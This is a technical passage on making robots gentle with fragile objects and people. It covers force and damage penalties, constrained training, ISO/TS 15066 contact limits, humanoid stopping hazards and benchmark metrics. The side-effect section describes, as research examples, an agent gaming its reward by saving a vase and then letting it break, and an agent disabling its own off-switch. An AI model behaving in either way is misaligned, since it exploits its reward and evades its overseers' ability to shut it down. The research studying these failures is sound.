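The weight w states how much task reward one unit of cost is worth, and builders often have to guess it. The alternative is a constrained objective, which sets a budget for the cost. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, a simulation framework that estimates damage, write it as

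maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ ĉ,

where γ discounts later steps and ĉ is the damage budget. A common way to solve such a problem is to replace w with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which training adjusts. The policy maximises reward minus λ times cost, and after each batch of attempts

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − ĉ)),

where C is the measured average cost and η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while it has budget to spare.

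For the mug, let the cost be 1 if it breaks and the budget be 1%. As before, a fixed grip of x newtons between 2 and 6 N holds the mug with probability (x − 2)/4 and breaks it with probability 0.005(x − 2). The policy therefore maximises

(x − 2)(0.25 − 0.005λ).

Below λ = 50, the best grip is 6 N, which breaks 2% of mugs, so λ rises. Above 50, the best grip is 2 N, which breaks none, so λ falls. Training can swing between these two grips and meet the 1% breakage budget only on average. A steady 4 N grip would also meet the budget. The builder should therefore measure breakage for the final policy, because it may differ from the average over training.

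A budget on average damage can also allow rare but severe failures. If every object starts with 100 points of health and the budget is one point per task, a policy can meet it by scuffing each object slightly or by destroying one in a hundred. Both kinds of objective only shape what the policy learns and cannot stop a bad action once the robot is at work, so the fast controller still needs its force cap.

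### When the policy learns not to touch

Penalties can also prevent a policy from learning the task at all. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early study of the problem, trained a simulated five-fingered hand to press a block with more than 5 N. They defined impact as the increase in force m between two readings, and charged

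m / (1 + e^(−2(m − 2)))

for each fingertip. Jumping from zero to 5 N in one step costs about 5.0, while rising in five steps of 1 N costs about 0.6 in total. Success earned a reward of 1, so a gentle press was worth making.

An untrained policy hits the block at random, so it collects impact penalties long before it first succeeds. In these experiments, policies trained with the penalty reliably learned to avoid contact.

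Huang and colleagues' remedy was to reward the policy for curiosity about the penalty. Five networks learned to predict the penalty for each action, and the policy earned extra reward when they predicted badly, provided the penalty was small. With this reward, the policy learned to press gently about as fast as an unpenalised policy learned to press hard. Rewarding curiosity about how the hand and block would move did not help in the same way.

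They then made the block "break" if the force rose by more than 3 N between readings, which ended the attempt with a negative reward. Policies trained on the task reward alone now failed too, because a few early breakages taught them to avoid the block. Combining the impact penalty with curiosity about that penalty again worked best, both in simulation and on a real hand pressing a foam block. However, this block broke only when the force rose too fast, so the policy could apply any amount of force if it did so gradually, whereas enough force would break a cracked mug however gradually it was applied.

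Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects*, found the same failure with tofu. Their simulator calculates stress at many points inside the tofu, and the reward includes

−(1/β) × (0.8 σ_top + 0.2 σ_mean)²,

where σ_top is the median of the highest tenth of the stresses, σ_mean is the average over all points, and β is a scaling constant. The first term captures local pressure, which the mean can hide. The researchers avoided using the maximum because it varied too much between runs.

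The researchers tried two remedies for contact avoidance. The first was a curriculum in which the policy learned to handle a rigid block of the same shape before moving to soft tofu and the stress penalty. By then it had already learned to reach and lift the object. The second added 20 human demonstrations to the training data, so that half of every batch came from people handling tofu carefully. The table gives results for lifting a cylinder of simulated tofu, averaged over three training runs.

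| Training | Lifted | Peak stress in successful lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 90% | 32.9 kPa |
| With stress penalty | 0% | None |
| With demonstrations | 95% | 23.9 kPa |
| With penalty and curriculum | 90% | 22.6 kPa |
| With penalty and demonstrations | 97% | 17.8 kPa |
| With all three | 98% | 16.9 kPa |

The "lifted" column includes damaged tofu, so it is not a safe success rate. A policy that copied the demonstrations without reinforcement learning had a lower peak stress, 13.4 kPa, but lifted the tofu only 44% of the time. Contact avoidance also depended on the task. When the robot had to push the tofu across a table, it still succeeded 72% of the time with the penalty alone, perhaps because pushing needs less stress than lifting.

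To measure gentleness on a real robot, the researchers had it lift a foam block soaked with 21 g of water and weighed the water it squeezed out. The policy trained on task reward alone lifted the foam in all ten trials but lost 42% of the water. The policy trained with the penalty and demonstrations also succeeded every time and lost 10%. Adding the curriculum lowered the successes to nine and raised the loss to 22%.

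The robot had only a depth camera and no force sensor. It learned motions that suit tofu of typical softness, and it could not feel that one piece was weaker than the rest.

An operator who controls a robot remotely often can't feel its contacts, so they may press too hard during a demonstration. In *Force-Modulated Dexterity* (Yuan, Held and colleagues, 2026), a controller corrects the operator's commands during the demonstration. When the robot picks up a thin card, for example, the finger retreats if it presses on the table with more than 3 N. A policy trained on the corrected commands lifted the card more often than one trained on the raw commands and given the same correction after training.

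### Training with a force limit

Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, trained assembly policies whose force limit the user can choose after training. The penalty is

−β × max(0, ‖F‖ − F_limit),

where F is the contact force and β is the penalty's weight. The limit F_limit changes between training attempts, and the policy receives it as an input, as He and Deng's insertion policy does. Training also varies friction, part mass and controller settings without revealing them, so the policy has to judge from the measured force how far to move.

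Noseworthy and colleagues trained a policy entirely in simulation, then tested it on a real arm. The robot's estimates of the parts' positions were off by up to 5 mm, so it had to search for a hole or thread by touch. In 45 trials per task, the policy inserted a peg 84% of the time, meshed a gear 98% of the time and threaded a nut 69% of the time. A similar policy trained without force readings, a force penalty or varied dynamics succeeded 64%, 69% and 40% of the time. Average peak forces were 3 to 5 N lower with the full method.

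Lower force improved success because hard contact made the parts slip in the gripper. When the researchers removed the penalty but kept the same controller setting, peg success fell to 71% and the average peak force rose from 12.8 to 16.6 N. Without the penalty, the nut slipped out of the gripper every time.

The policy learns to respect the force limit but may still exceed it. In a separate test with a limit of 7.5 N, the mean force stayed low across five controller settings. But peak force can be much higher than the mean. In the main peg trials, the mean was 5.5 N and the average peak was 12.8 N. A cracked mug that fails at 6 N would break at that peak, even though the mean force was below 6 N.

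When nobody knows how much force a task needs, the method starts with a limit of 7.5 N and raises it by 5 N after each failed attempt. The policy also learns to predict whether it has succeeded, and the robot uses this prediction to decide when to stop. A plastic buckle that needed 15 N clicked into place in all ten trials, and the policy detected success in eight. In one trial, the buckle closed while the limit was still 12.5 N, so the policy must have exceeded the limit.

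This is a sensible way to find the force a sturdy buckle needs. With a fragile object, a failed attempt shows that the task needs more force but not that the object can withstand it, so the prior should determine how far the limit may rise. Noseworthy and colleagues also note that one limit for a whole task can be too crude. The buckle needs a low limit while the robot aligns the two halves and a high one only for the final push.

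### Spikes that a median hides

Builders can also add a force penalty to a policy that already works. In *PAC-ACT*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) began with a policy that had learned from 800 demonstrations to trace the inner edge of a rubber-and-metal ring with a probe. They then continued training it with reinforcement learning, penalizing jerky motion, delay and contact forces above 60 N. A further penalty kept the new actions close to the original policy's. Because the original policy already touches the ring, this penalty discourages the new one from avoiding contact.

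The whole study ran in simulation. The gentler policy raised the success rate from 60% to 100% and cut the average attempt from 485 steps to 171. The table compares the gentler policy's forces over 50 runs with those of the original policy (ACT) and two others that learned by imitation.

| Policy | Median peak | Mean force | Highest force | Runs exceeding 60 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 105.4 N | 38.7 N | 8,453 N | 20% |
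| Diffusion Policy | 6.8 N | 12.3 N | 3,145 N | 56% |
| π0.5 | 8.4 N | 33.0 N | 7,349 N | 88% |
| PAC-ACT | 20.7 N | 3.9 N | 121 N | 6% |

Diffusion Policy had the lowest median peak force, yet it exceeded 60 N in more than half its runs. PAC-ACT reduced the median from 105.4 to 20.7 N, but its reductions in the highest force and in the share of runs above 60 N are more informative about breakage.

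The medians also can't be medians of each run's highest force, because then at least half of ACT's runs would have exceeded 60 N, and only 20% did. They may be medians over separate contacts within the runs. Forces of thousands of newtons probably come from the simulator's hard surfaces, since a real arm would stop or break before reaching them.

Pang and colleagues trained one version without any of the detailed penalties but report only its success rate, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the force penalty, and smoother motion may account for much of the improvement. None of the policies receives force readings when it runs, and even the best one exceeded 60 N in 6% of runs.

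### Penalising estimated damage

A force penalty treats 10 N on a walnut and 10 N on an egg alike unless the builder sets separate limits. Balaji and colleagues' simulator converts force into damage for each object instead. It splits the contact forces on a part into F∥, along the part's acceleration, and F⊥, at right angles to it. The first is large in collisions and the second in steady squeezing. The damage in each step is

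d = Λ × max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − E, 0),

where α and β state how sensitive the part is to each kind of load, E is the load it can bear and Λ is how fast damage grows beyond that. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses d at each step, and its health equals that of its most damaged part. Similar formulas cover heat and spilled water.

This health score suits objects that wear gradually better than ones that snap. Suppose E is 6 N and each newton above it removes one point of health per step. Two steps at 8 N would then reduce health from 100 to 96. In their imitation-learning tests, Balaji and colleagues count a task as safe if health stays above 95, so this squeeze would pass, even though it would break a real mug with a 6 N threshold. They recommend a low E and a high Λ for brittle objects, which brings the score closer to how such objects break, but people still have to enter these values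 for each part.

Damage estimates can improve training without any change to the reward. For five household tasks, operators gave demonstrations either with or without a live display of each object's health. Policies trained on all the demonstrations often finished the task but caused damage along the way. One such policy wiped a counter successfully in every trial, but safely in only 35% of them. Safe completion rose substantially when the researchers used only demonstrations recorded with the display, or removed every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95.

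In reinforcement learning, subtracting the damage from the task reward raised safe completion from 13% to 33% for putting a cereal box on a crowded shelf, and from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water. For placing a plate, safe completion rose from almost 0% to over 80% with a policy trained from scratch. The shelf task improved least, perhaps because the method used there could only steer an existing policy, not change it.

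Some of the improvement carried over to a real arm. In 20 trials of shelving and pouring, a policy trained on filtered demonstrations behaved unsafely in 15%, compared with 75% for one trained on demonstrations recorded without the display. Unsafe behaviour meant toppling fragile objects or spilling water on a laptop, so the trials measured how well the robot avoided objects it could see and did not test its grip force.

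Balaji and colleagues also ran GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, without further training. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts but without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of attempts but safely in only 8%. These results show that a completion rate is a poor indicator of force. The damage in such tasks includes harm to the appliance and the robot, so the scores don't measure only care with fragile objects.

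### Training for hidden fragility

None of these experiments used objects that looked the same but could bear different amounts of force. Ikemura and colleagues varied the tofu's stiffness and friction, but not its strength. Huang and colleagues' block always broke at the same rise in force. Noseworthy and colleagues came closest by varying the stiffness of a buckle's springs during training without giving the policy that information, but this hid the force needed rather than the force that would cause damage.

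The same technique should work for damage thresholds. The simulator draws each mug's threshold from the prior, independently of its colour, shape, weight and stiffness. The policy receives only what a real robot would sense. A second network, used only during training to estimate future reward, can take the threshold as an input, which speeds up learning without revealing the threshold to the policy. If the grip force exceeds the threshold, the mug breaks and the policy receives a penalty.

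Breakages are too rare for this to work well without adjustment. In the running example, a 6 N grip breaks about 20 mugs in 1,000 and a 5.4 N grip about 17, a difference that chance could easily produce. If half the simulated mugs are cracked, the same grips break about 200 and 170. Training must then multiply the results for cracked mugs by 0.1 and those for sound mugs by 1.9 to restore the true shares of 5% and 95%. Without these weights, the policy would learn to grip as if half of all mugs were cracked.

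The penalty for exceeding the highest force so far avoids the problem because it replaces each random breakage with its probability. This works only if a weak mug gives no sign of weakness before it breaks. A policy that should stop at a crackle must be trained on individual mugs that crackle, including some that crackle too late and some that crackle when they aren't about to break. If the crackle is a more reliable warning in simulation than in reality, the policy will learn to rely on it too much.

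Builders may also want to give bad outcomes extra weight, for instance by training on conditional value at risk instead of average reward. This can make the robot avoid contact again. In the earlier calculation, a robot judged on its worst 5% of outcomes left the mug alone once the penalty for breaking it reached 2.5 times the penalty for a failed grip. A robot trained this way would learn to do the same, and its learning curve would not show whether it was sensibly refusing or had never discovered how to lift. Limiting the share of mugs broken while rewarding each mug lifted makes the trade-off easier to see.

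### Penalising changes to the world

In AI safety, "impact" refers to an agent's side effects, the changes it makes that its task didn't call for, and not just to the force of a collision. A reward for carrying a box across a room doesn't penalize a robot for breaking a vase in its way. Nobody can list every such object in advance, so researchers have looked for a general penalty on disruption.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise actions that put possible states of the world out of reach. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain and immediate. If s is the current state and s′ is a baseline for comparison, the penalty is

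d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

averaged over all N states y. Breaking a vase removes every future in which the vase is whole, so it costs a lot. Moving the vase costs little, because the agent can move it back.

The baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In one test, such an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt would save it, collect the reward and put it back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. The proposed solution is to compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, and to project both outcomes forward to catch delayed effects.

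Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions R_i and estimates how well it could pursue each one. Q_i(s, a) is the best total reward the agent could collect under R_i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

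The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. If it applied only to losses, the agent could disable its own off-switch without penalty, because staying on increases its ability to achieve almost any goal.

Both groups tested these ideas in gridworlds, which are simulated grids of squares. In one, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. A simple penalty on irreversibility failed because either way of moving the box incurred the maximum penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility avoided this failure, as well as the sushi and vase problems, when each compared the result of an action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for that step.

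Turner and colleagues chose their extra reward functions at random, and as few as five were enough to make the agent careful, although none was written specifically for boxes or vases. Their version that learned without a model of the world failed the off-switch test because it compared only one step of action with one step of inaction, and the shutdown came later.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extended attainable utility preservation from reward estimates to any scoring function. It also adjusts λ while the agent is working, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. That guarantee would be useful for a robot working in a canteen, but of little use for one handling a single heirloom.

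### A side-effect penalty for the mug

Suppose the world has three states: the mug is whole on the counter, whole on the shelf, or broken. The robot can reach all three from either whole state, but only the broken state once the mug is broken. If we ignore how long each change takes, moving the mug to the shelf has no penalty, and breaking it has a penalty of 2/3 because two of the three states become unreachable. This penalty can be computed without telling the robot that mugs are fragile or valuable.

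Two such mugs have nine combined states. Breaking the first mug leaves three within reach, a penalty of 6/9, and breaking the second leaves one, a further penalty of 2/9. So the robot has three times as much reason to be careful with the first mug as with the second, which no owner would want. Attainable utility preservation avoids this if the extra rewards include a separate one for each mug.

On a real robot, "doing nothing" should also be defined carefully, as staying still and keeping the grip. Krakovna and colleagues define it as the agent being switched off for a step. If the gripper opens when it loses power, the baseline for a robot holding a mug is that the mug falls to the floor. Relative reachability would then not penalise the robot for dropping the mug, and attainable utility preservation would penalise it for continuing to hold on.

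Choosing the penalty weight, λ, is also difficult. Turner and colleagues used λ = 0.67 and a reward of 1 for finishing. If breaking the mug ruined every extra goal, the penalty would be 0.67, so the agent would still break it if it had no other way to finish. Raising λ above 1 stopped their agent from finishing, because reaching the goal ended the episode and so ruled out every extra goal. A household robot keeps working after each task, so it could use a higher weight.

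The largest problem is that the penalty depends on what the robot's model predicts. If every mug in the model can bear 200 N, a 6 N grip has no predicted side effects and the penalty is zero. With the running example's prior, the same grip has a 2% chance of breaking the mug and an expected penalty of 0.013. The penalty can't supply the information about cracks that comes from the prior, and it also misses damage that the model doesn't represent, such as a small internal crack.

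Direct force penalties need the same prior to set the limit, but they act on something a robot can measure within a millisecond, and they have already made real robots gentler. Side-effect penalties work better when the harm doesn't come from the force the robot is measuring, such as when its elbow knocks a glass off the table or it leaves a mug on the edge of a shelf. The evidence for them so far comes from gridworlds, and comparing all reachable states isn't practical in a kitchen. Balaji and colleagues' damage signal is a workable compromise for training, since it covers every object in the simulated room without a separate rule for each task. For the grip itself, a builder should rely on a penalty for peak force or estimated breakage, with thresholds that vary between identical-looking objects, and on a force cap that stays in place after training.

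## When the fragile thing is a person

People can also be more fragile than they look. Osteoporosis weakens bones, often without symptoms until one breaks, and a robot's camera can't detect it. As with a mug, a robot can't judge from appearance alone how much force a person can safely take, but here a mistake could injure someone. Researchers can't injure volunteers to measure that limit, but standards bodies have published contact limits for people that builders can use as a starting point.

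### Limits for each part of the body

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2016, covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people. One safety method it describes, power and force limiting, permits contact but limits how hard it may be. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the limits the specification adopted.

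The list divides the body into 12 regions, each with a force limit, and 29 points, each with a pressure limit. A robot fails the check if it exceeds either limit. The basic limits apply to sustained contact, such as a hand caught between the robot and a table. For a brief bump that a person can recoil from, the limits double, except on the skull, forehead and face, where they stay the same. DGUV tells designers to keep robots away from the head if they can.

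If the contact spreads evenly over an area A, the largest allowed force is

F(A) = min(pA, F_max),

where p is the pressure limit and F_max the force limit. Sharp edges reach the pressure limit first, and broad or padded surfaces reach the force limit first. The tool counts as part of the robot. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether a weak robot is still acceptable if it is handling a knife.

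The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which 100 people reported when pressure began to hurt. The limit for each point on the body is the third quartile of their answers, so about three-quarters of them already felt slight pain at that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries.

Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, report experiments meant to replace these limits with better ones. For sustained contact, a hand crank pressed a rod against the volunteer, who used a handheld switch to make the rod recoil at the first slight pain. For brief contact, a pendulum of about 6 or 16 kg struck the same spot a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they couldn't tense their muscles beforehand.

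The table compares the specification's force limits with the lowest new limit for any point in the same region, all in newtons. The new limits are also third quartiles.

| Region | Specification, sustained | Specification, brief | New, sustained | New, brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 65 | 50 | 70 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 420 | 70 | 110 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 60 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 60 | 80 |
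| Upper arm | 150 | 300 | 70 | 130 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 | 130 | 250 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 260 | 150 | 270 |

The old limits hold up well for hands and lower legs, but for most of the trunk they are two to four times the new ones. Behrens and Pliske also measured lower pressure thresholds than the Mainz study at most points and recommend using their own values. Their pressure results for sustained contact come from only 11 people, although they cite a South Korean study with similar findings.

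### From allowed force to allowed speed

The impact formula from earlier turns a force limit into a speed limit. Suppose a robot arm with 20 kg of moving parts carries a 2 kg load and might bump someone's chest. By the specification's rule of half the moving mass plus the payload, the arm counts as 12 kg. If the person's trunk counts as 40 kg, the reduced mass is 9.2 kg. DGUV gives the chest a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m, so the limit of 280 N for a brief bump allows

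v = 280 / √(9.2 × 25,000) ≈ 0.58 m/s.

With the new limit of 110 N, the allowed speed is 0.23 m/s.

Those speeds assume a blunt surface. If an edge touches the breastbone over only 0.5 cm², the old pressure limit of 240 N/cm² for brief contact allows 120 N and 0.25 m/s. The new limit of 90 N/cm² allows only 45 N and 0.09 m/s. Rounding or padding the edge would usually be better than slowing the arm that much.

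Installers then check the result by measurement. In an example from *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), a guide from DGUV's research institute, IFA, an installer makes the robot strike a sprung measuring device that stands in for a hand or arm. If the reading is too high, the installer can lower the robot's monitored speed and measure again. IFA warns that many installations exceed the limits unnecessarily because of incorrect safety parameters.

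Under DGUV's measuring rules, only limits on force and speed that qualify as safety functions count. The installer has to switch off any other limits or assume the worst case. A policy's learned gentleness therefore does not count in this test, and the robot must stay within the limits even if the policy commands its highest speed.

### Whom the limits describe

Behrens and Pliske turned away everyone above working age, and physicians accepted only volunteers without conditions that might cause complications or distort the results. The five groups had average ages between 36 and 42. This was a reasonable way to protect the volunteers, but it means the limits describe healthy adults of working age.

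Even these adults differed widely. In 79 results for a blunt blow to the calf, pain began anywhere from 67 to 610 N. The resulting limit is 280 N, a force that hurts three-quarters of people, whereas the robot handling the mug planned around a force that would break only 1 or 2% of mugs. The limit for people is defensible only because slight pain is not damage. In these experiments, pain began at forces well below those that cause severe injury.

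Frail people may not have that margin between pain and injury. Osteoporosis lowers the force that breaks a rib, but there is no reason to expect it to lower the force that hurts by the same amount. Someone with nerve damage from diabetes may feel little pain even as an injury begins. Pain is then no longer a dependable warning, so a force limit based on it doesn't show how much force the body can bear.

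The experiments pressed or struck the skin at right angles, but thin, aged skin can also tear when something drags sideways across it. A robot hand that slides along a forearm could cause such a tear while staying below every limit in the table. Hours of lying on a mattress can also cause pressure sores, at pressures far below those that hurt in a brief test.

Children are shorter than adults as well as weaker, so a path that keeps a robot's arm away from adults' heads may still bring it into contact with a child's. A robot hand moving 1.1 m above the floor is at the height of an adult's trunk and a six-year-old's face. In the specification, the limit for a brief bump is 220 N on the abdomen but 65 N on the face.

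None of these experiments can show how much lower the limits should be for frail people or children, and testing more healthy volunteers would not help. Even without health screening, small groups could miss rare conditions. If one person in 50 had very brittle bones, a random group of 20 would have a 67% chance of including none. Accident records and tests on donated bone could provide better evidence about damage, but neither would show how fragile a particular person is.

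### Standards for factories, homes and humanoids

In 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, an engineering guide, refers readers to ISO/TS 15066 or to the second part, ISO 10218-2:2025, for the force and pressure limits. Someone designing a factory robot now should use the 2025 edition.

These documents don't cover homes. DGUV's guide expressly excludes household, service and medical robots. Personal care robots, which serve, carry or physically assist people, have a separate standard, ISO 13482, first published in 2014. It relies heavily on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so the manufacturer still has to decide how much force a frail user can bear.

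Humanoids must also keep their balance. ISO has been drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, but this standard would not cover humanoids in homes. *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (Robotics & Automation News, December 2026) described safety standards specific to humanoids as still in development, while one market researcher projected shipments of more than 50,000 humanoids that year. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that standards lag behind the technology.

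### When stopping causes harm

A robot arm bolted to a table can usually stop safely by cutting its power and applying its brakes, but a humanoid robot that does this may fall on someone.

Suppose a 60 kg humanoid, 1.6 m tall, locks its joints while leaning by one degree, then topples like a uniform rod. It takes about 1.4 seconds to reach a lean of 30 degrees. By then its head is moving at 2.5 m/s with an effective mass of 20 kg. If the head hits a standing adult's chest at that point, the impact formula gives a peak force of about 1,450 N, five times the specification's limit for a brief bump. The formula is only rough at such high forces, but its error is far too small to bring the force under the limit. A person on the floor is in even more danger, because the head would hit them at almost 7 m/s.

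A robot that goes limp can also hurt people. Its knees fold, so it probably lands closer to its feet, but its full weight can still fall on a child or a pet beside it. If the robot was helping someone out of a chair, that person falls too. DGUV requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes. On a humanoid, that switch could drop the robot onto the person it has trapped.

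A better emergency stop would halt the arms but keep the legs powered, lowering the robot into a stable crouch before switching off. A fast controller can begin this within the 1.4 seconds unless the fault has disabled the balance controller, which separate safety hardware makes less likely. Generative Bionics, an Italian company, is combining independent safety controls with a touch-sensitive skin over the whole robot, and plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027. Since no controller is certain to work, people who might be frail should also stay farther away than the robot is tall, unless it is already sitting or kneeling.

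### What is known about humanoid impacts

The most serious public claims about humanoid contact forces come from a lawsuit against the American company Figure AI. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in a California federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company fired him for warning executives about its robots.

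Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports Gruendel's claim that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot struck with forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". He estimated that it could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. The suit also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and punched a refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door, and that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked.

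Figure AI denies the allegations. A spokesperson said that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel's complaint, however, states that the company told him on 2 September 2025 that the reason was a "change in direction", according to the law firm DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

Gruendel filed the suit, and the company disputes it. The impact forces, the refrigerator incident and the reason for the dismissal remain allegations. The summaries by Landymore and DDG give no force in newtons, contact area or body region, so outsiders cannot compare the tests with the published limits. Depending on the body part and type of contact, twenty times Behrens and Pliske's limits could be anywhere from 1,000 to 9,600 N. The claim is physically plausible, since even the toppling robot in the earlier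 calculation produces more than 1,000 N, but confirming it would take test data.

Another incident did injure someone. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents, records that the kick hurt the engineer but also gives no force. Manufacturers could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing peak forces and pressures for each body region, measured at the highest speed the hardware allows.

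### Choosing a limit for a person the robot doesn't know

A builder could set one low force limit for everyone. This protects people whose frailty nobody has noticed, and the robot needs no information about them. But it also makes the robot slower and less useful. If the limit for a brief bump to the chest were 50 N, the arm in the earlier example could move at only 0.10 m/s, and a 60 cm reach would take about six seconds instead of one. The robot can recover some of that time by moving faster when nobody is within reach.

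A low limit also rules out some kinds of help. Taking 30% of a 70 kg person's weight as they stand up requires about 206 N. That exceeds even the specification's sustained limit of 160 N for the lower arm, so by that standard the robot can't safely provide this much support by pulling on the person's forearm. It would have to support the trunk over a wide padded area or leave the task to a human carer.

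Alternatively, the robot could use information about the person, such as their age, a diagnosis or a recent fall, to set its limit. It could then move quickly around a healthy adult and carefully around someone with osteoporosis. But this requires sensitive health data, and people may not know how fragile their own bones are. Employees may also not want their employer to learn about a condition just so that a robot will slow down.

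Guessing frailty from someone's appearance would be intrusive and unreliable. Suppose 10% of visitors to a clinic are frail, and a camera system recognises 80% of them and clears 95% of the others. About one in 44 of the people it clears would still be frail. A robot that used the higher force limit for everyone the system cleared would regularly use it on frail people.

The robot can reduce the privacy risk by storing only a force limit and a list of body parts to avoid, without the diagnosis behind them. It should keep this data on the device and let the person delete it. An unusually low limit still reveals something about the person's health. The robot could also endanger a frail person by mistaking them for someone with a higher limit, so it should always use the low default when it doesn't recognise a face or is unsure whose it is.

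The remaining choice is to allow no contact without consent. This respects people's wishes and suits deliberate contact such as washing someone's arm, where the person can also say which places hurt. This rule can't prevent accidental contact, because people walk into robots. If someone approaches at 1.6 m/s while the robot's hand moves towards them at 0.5 m/s and takes 0.4 seconds to stop, the robot may need up to 84 cm of clearance. Few kitchens have that much free space when two people are cooking. Consent is also hard to obtain from a young child or a person with severe dementia, and the robot has no time to ask before catching someone who is falling.

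Consent can't replace a force limit, because a person who agrees to be touched can still be injured. The most defensible arrangement for a home robot is probably a low default limit for accidental contact with anyone, and consent before any deliberate touch. Sharing personal information with the robot should be optional, and the robot should normally use it only to lower the limit. A higher limit for lifting or steadying someone should require that person's agreement, advice from a clinician who knows their condition, and contact surfaces that have passed measurement tests at that force.

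## What current benchmarks measure and what they find

An installer can check that a robot stays within a contact limit for people by having it strike a measuring device. Checking whether a policy avoids damaging objects costs more, because each failure breaks an object, such as an egg or a mug. Most researchers therefore test policies in simulation, where the standard benchmarks treat objects as rigid bodies and record only whether the robot finished the task. Several benchmarks from 2026 add checks on force or damage.

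### Counting outcomes

Let T be 1 if an attempt completes the task and 0 otherwise, and let P be 1 if the object survives undamaged. Over N attempts,

success rate = ΣT / N,

safe success rate = ΣTP / N,

preservation rate = ΣTP / ΣT.

The safe success rate is therefore the success rate times the preservation rate. A robot that completes only one lift in 100, without damage, has a preservation rate of 100% despite being nearly useless. A robot with a safe success rate of 40% may have left the other 60 of every 100 objects undamaged, or it may have broken them all. None of the three rates counts objects broken in failed attempts, so a builder should also report damage over all attempts.

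### Measuring force

Peak force, mean force and impulse need no limit. With a limit, a builder can also measure how long the force stays above it and by how much. Yuan and colleagues average the excess over the whole attempt:

E = (1/T) ∫ max(0, |f| − f_safe) dt,

where T is now the attempt's duration, f the measured force and f_safe the limit.

Suppose a robot holds an object for ten seconds with a force limit of 6 N. The grip is 3 N, apart from a two-second press at 7 N and a 20 ms spike to 12 N when the object bumps a shelf. The table shows the measures for this trace, for the same trace without the spike, and for the same trace without the press.

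| Measure | Full trace | Without the spike | Without the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak force | 12 N | 7 N | 12 N |
| Mean force | 3.82 N | 3.80 N | 3.02 N |
| Time above 6 N | 2.02 s | 2.00 s | 0.02 s |
| Mean excess | 0.212 N | 0.200 N | 0.012 N |
| Impulse | 38.2 N·s | 38.0 N·s | 30.2 N·s |

Removing the spike changes little except the peak force, but in the running example it cuts the share of mugs broken from 5% to 2.5%. Removing the press does not reduce breakage in that example, though it may well help more than removing the spike for soft fruit, which bruises gradually. The peak is also the easiest measure to get wrong. A logger that reads the force every 50 ms has a 60% chance of missing the spike, in which case it would record a peak of 7 N.

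Measurements on Yuan and colleagues' real robot hand show a similar disagreement. When operators drove screws, the force exceeded the limit in 0.4% of readings with a stiff controller and 0.3% with the force-correcting controller. But the mean excess was 0.186 N with the stiff controller and 0.002 N with the other, so the stiff controller's rare violations were far larger.

A robot can also apply little force and still perform a task poorly. A controller that yielded in every direction reduced the mean excess force in card picking from 0.32 N to 0.10 N, but success fell from 91% to 38%. Benchmarks that measure force therefore need to report success rates too.

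### How ManiPhysicsBench decides that an object broke

Park and colleagues go beyond a force limit by estimating whether each grasp would have damaged the object. Their library documents 91 objects: 50 from households, 33 from industry and 8 from laboratories. The robot tests use nine kinds of object in each of two simulators, SimplerEnv and LIBERO, with three for each type of damage: brittle fracture, lasting deformation of soft food, and crumpling of thin-walled containers.

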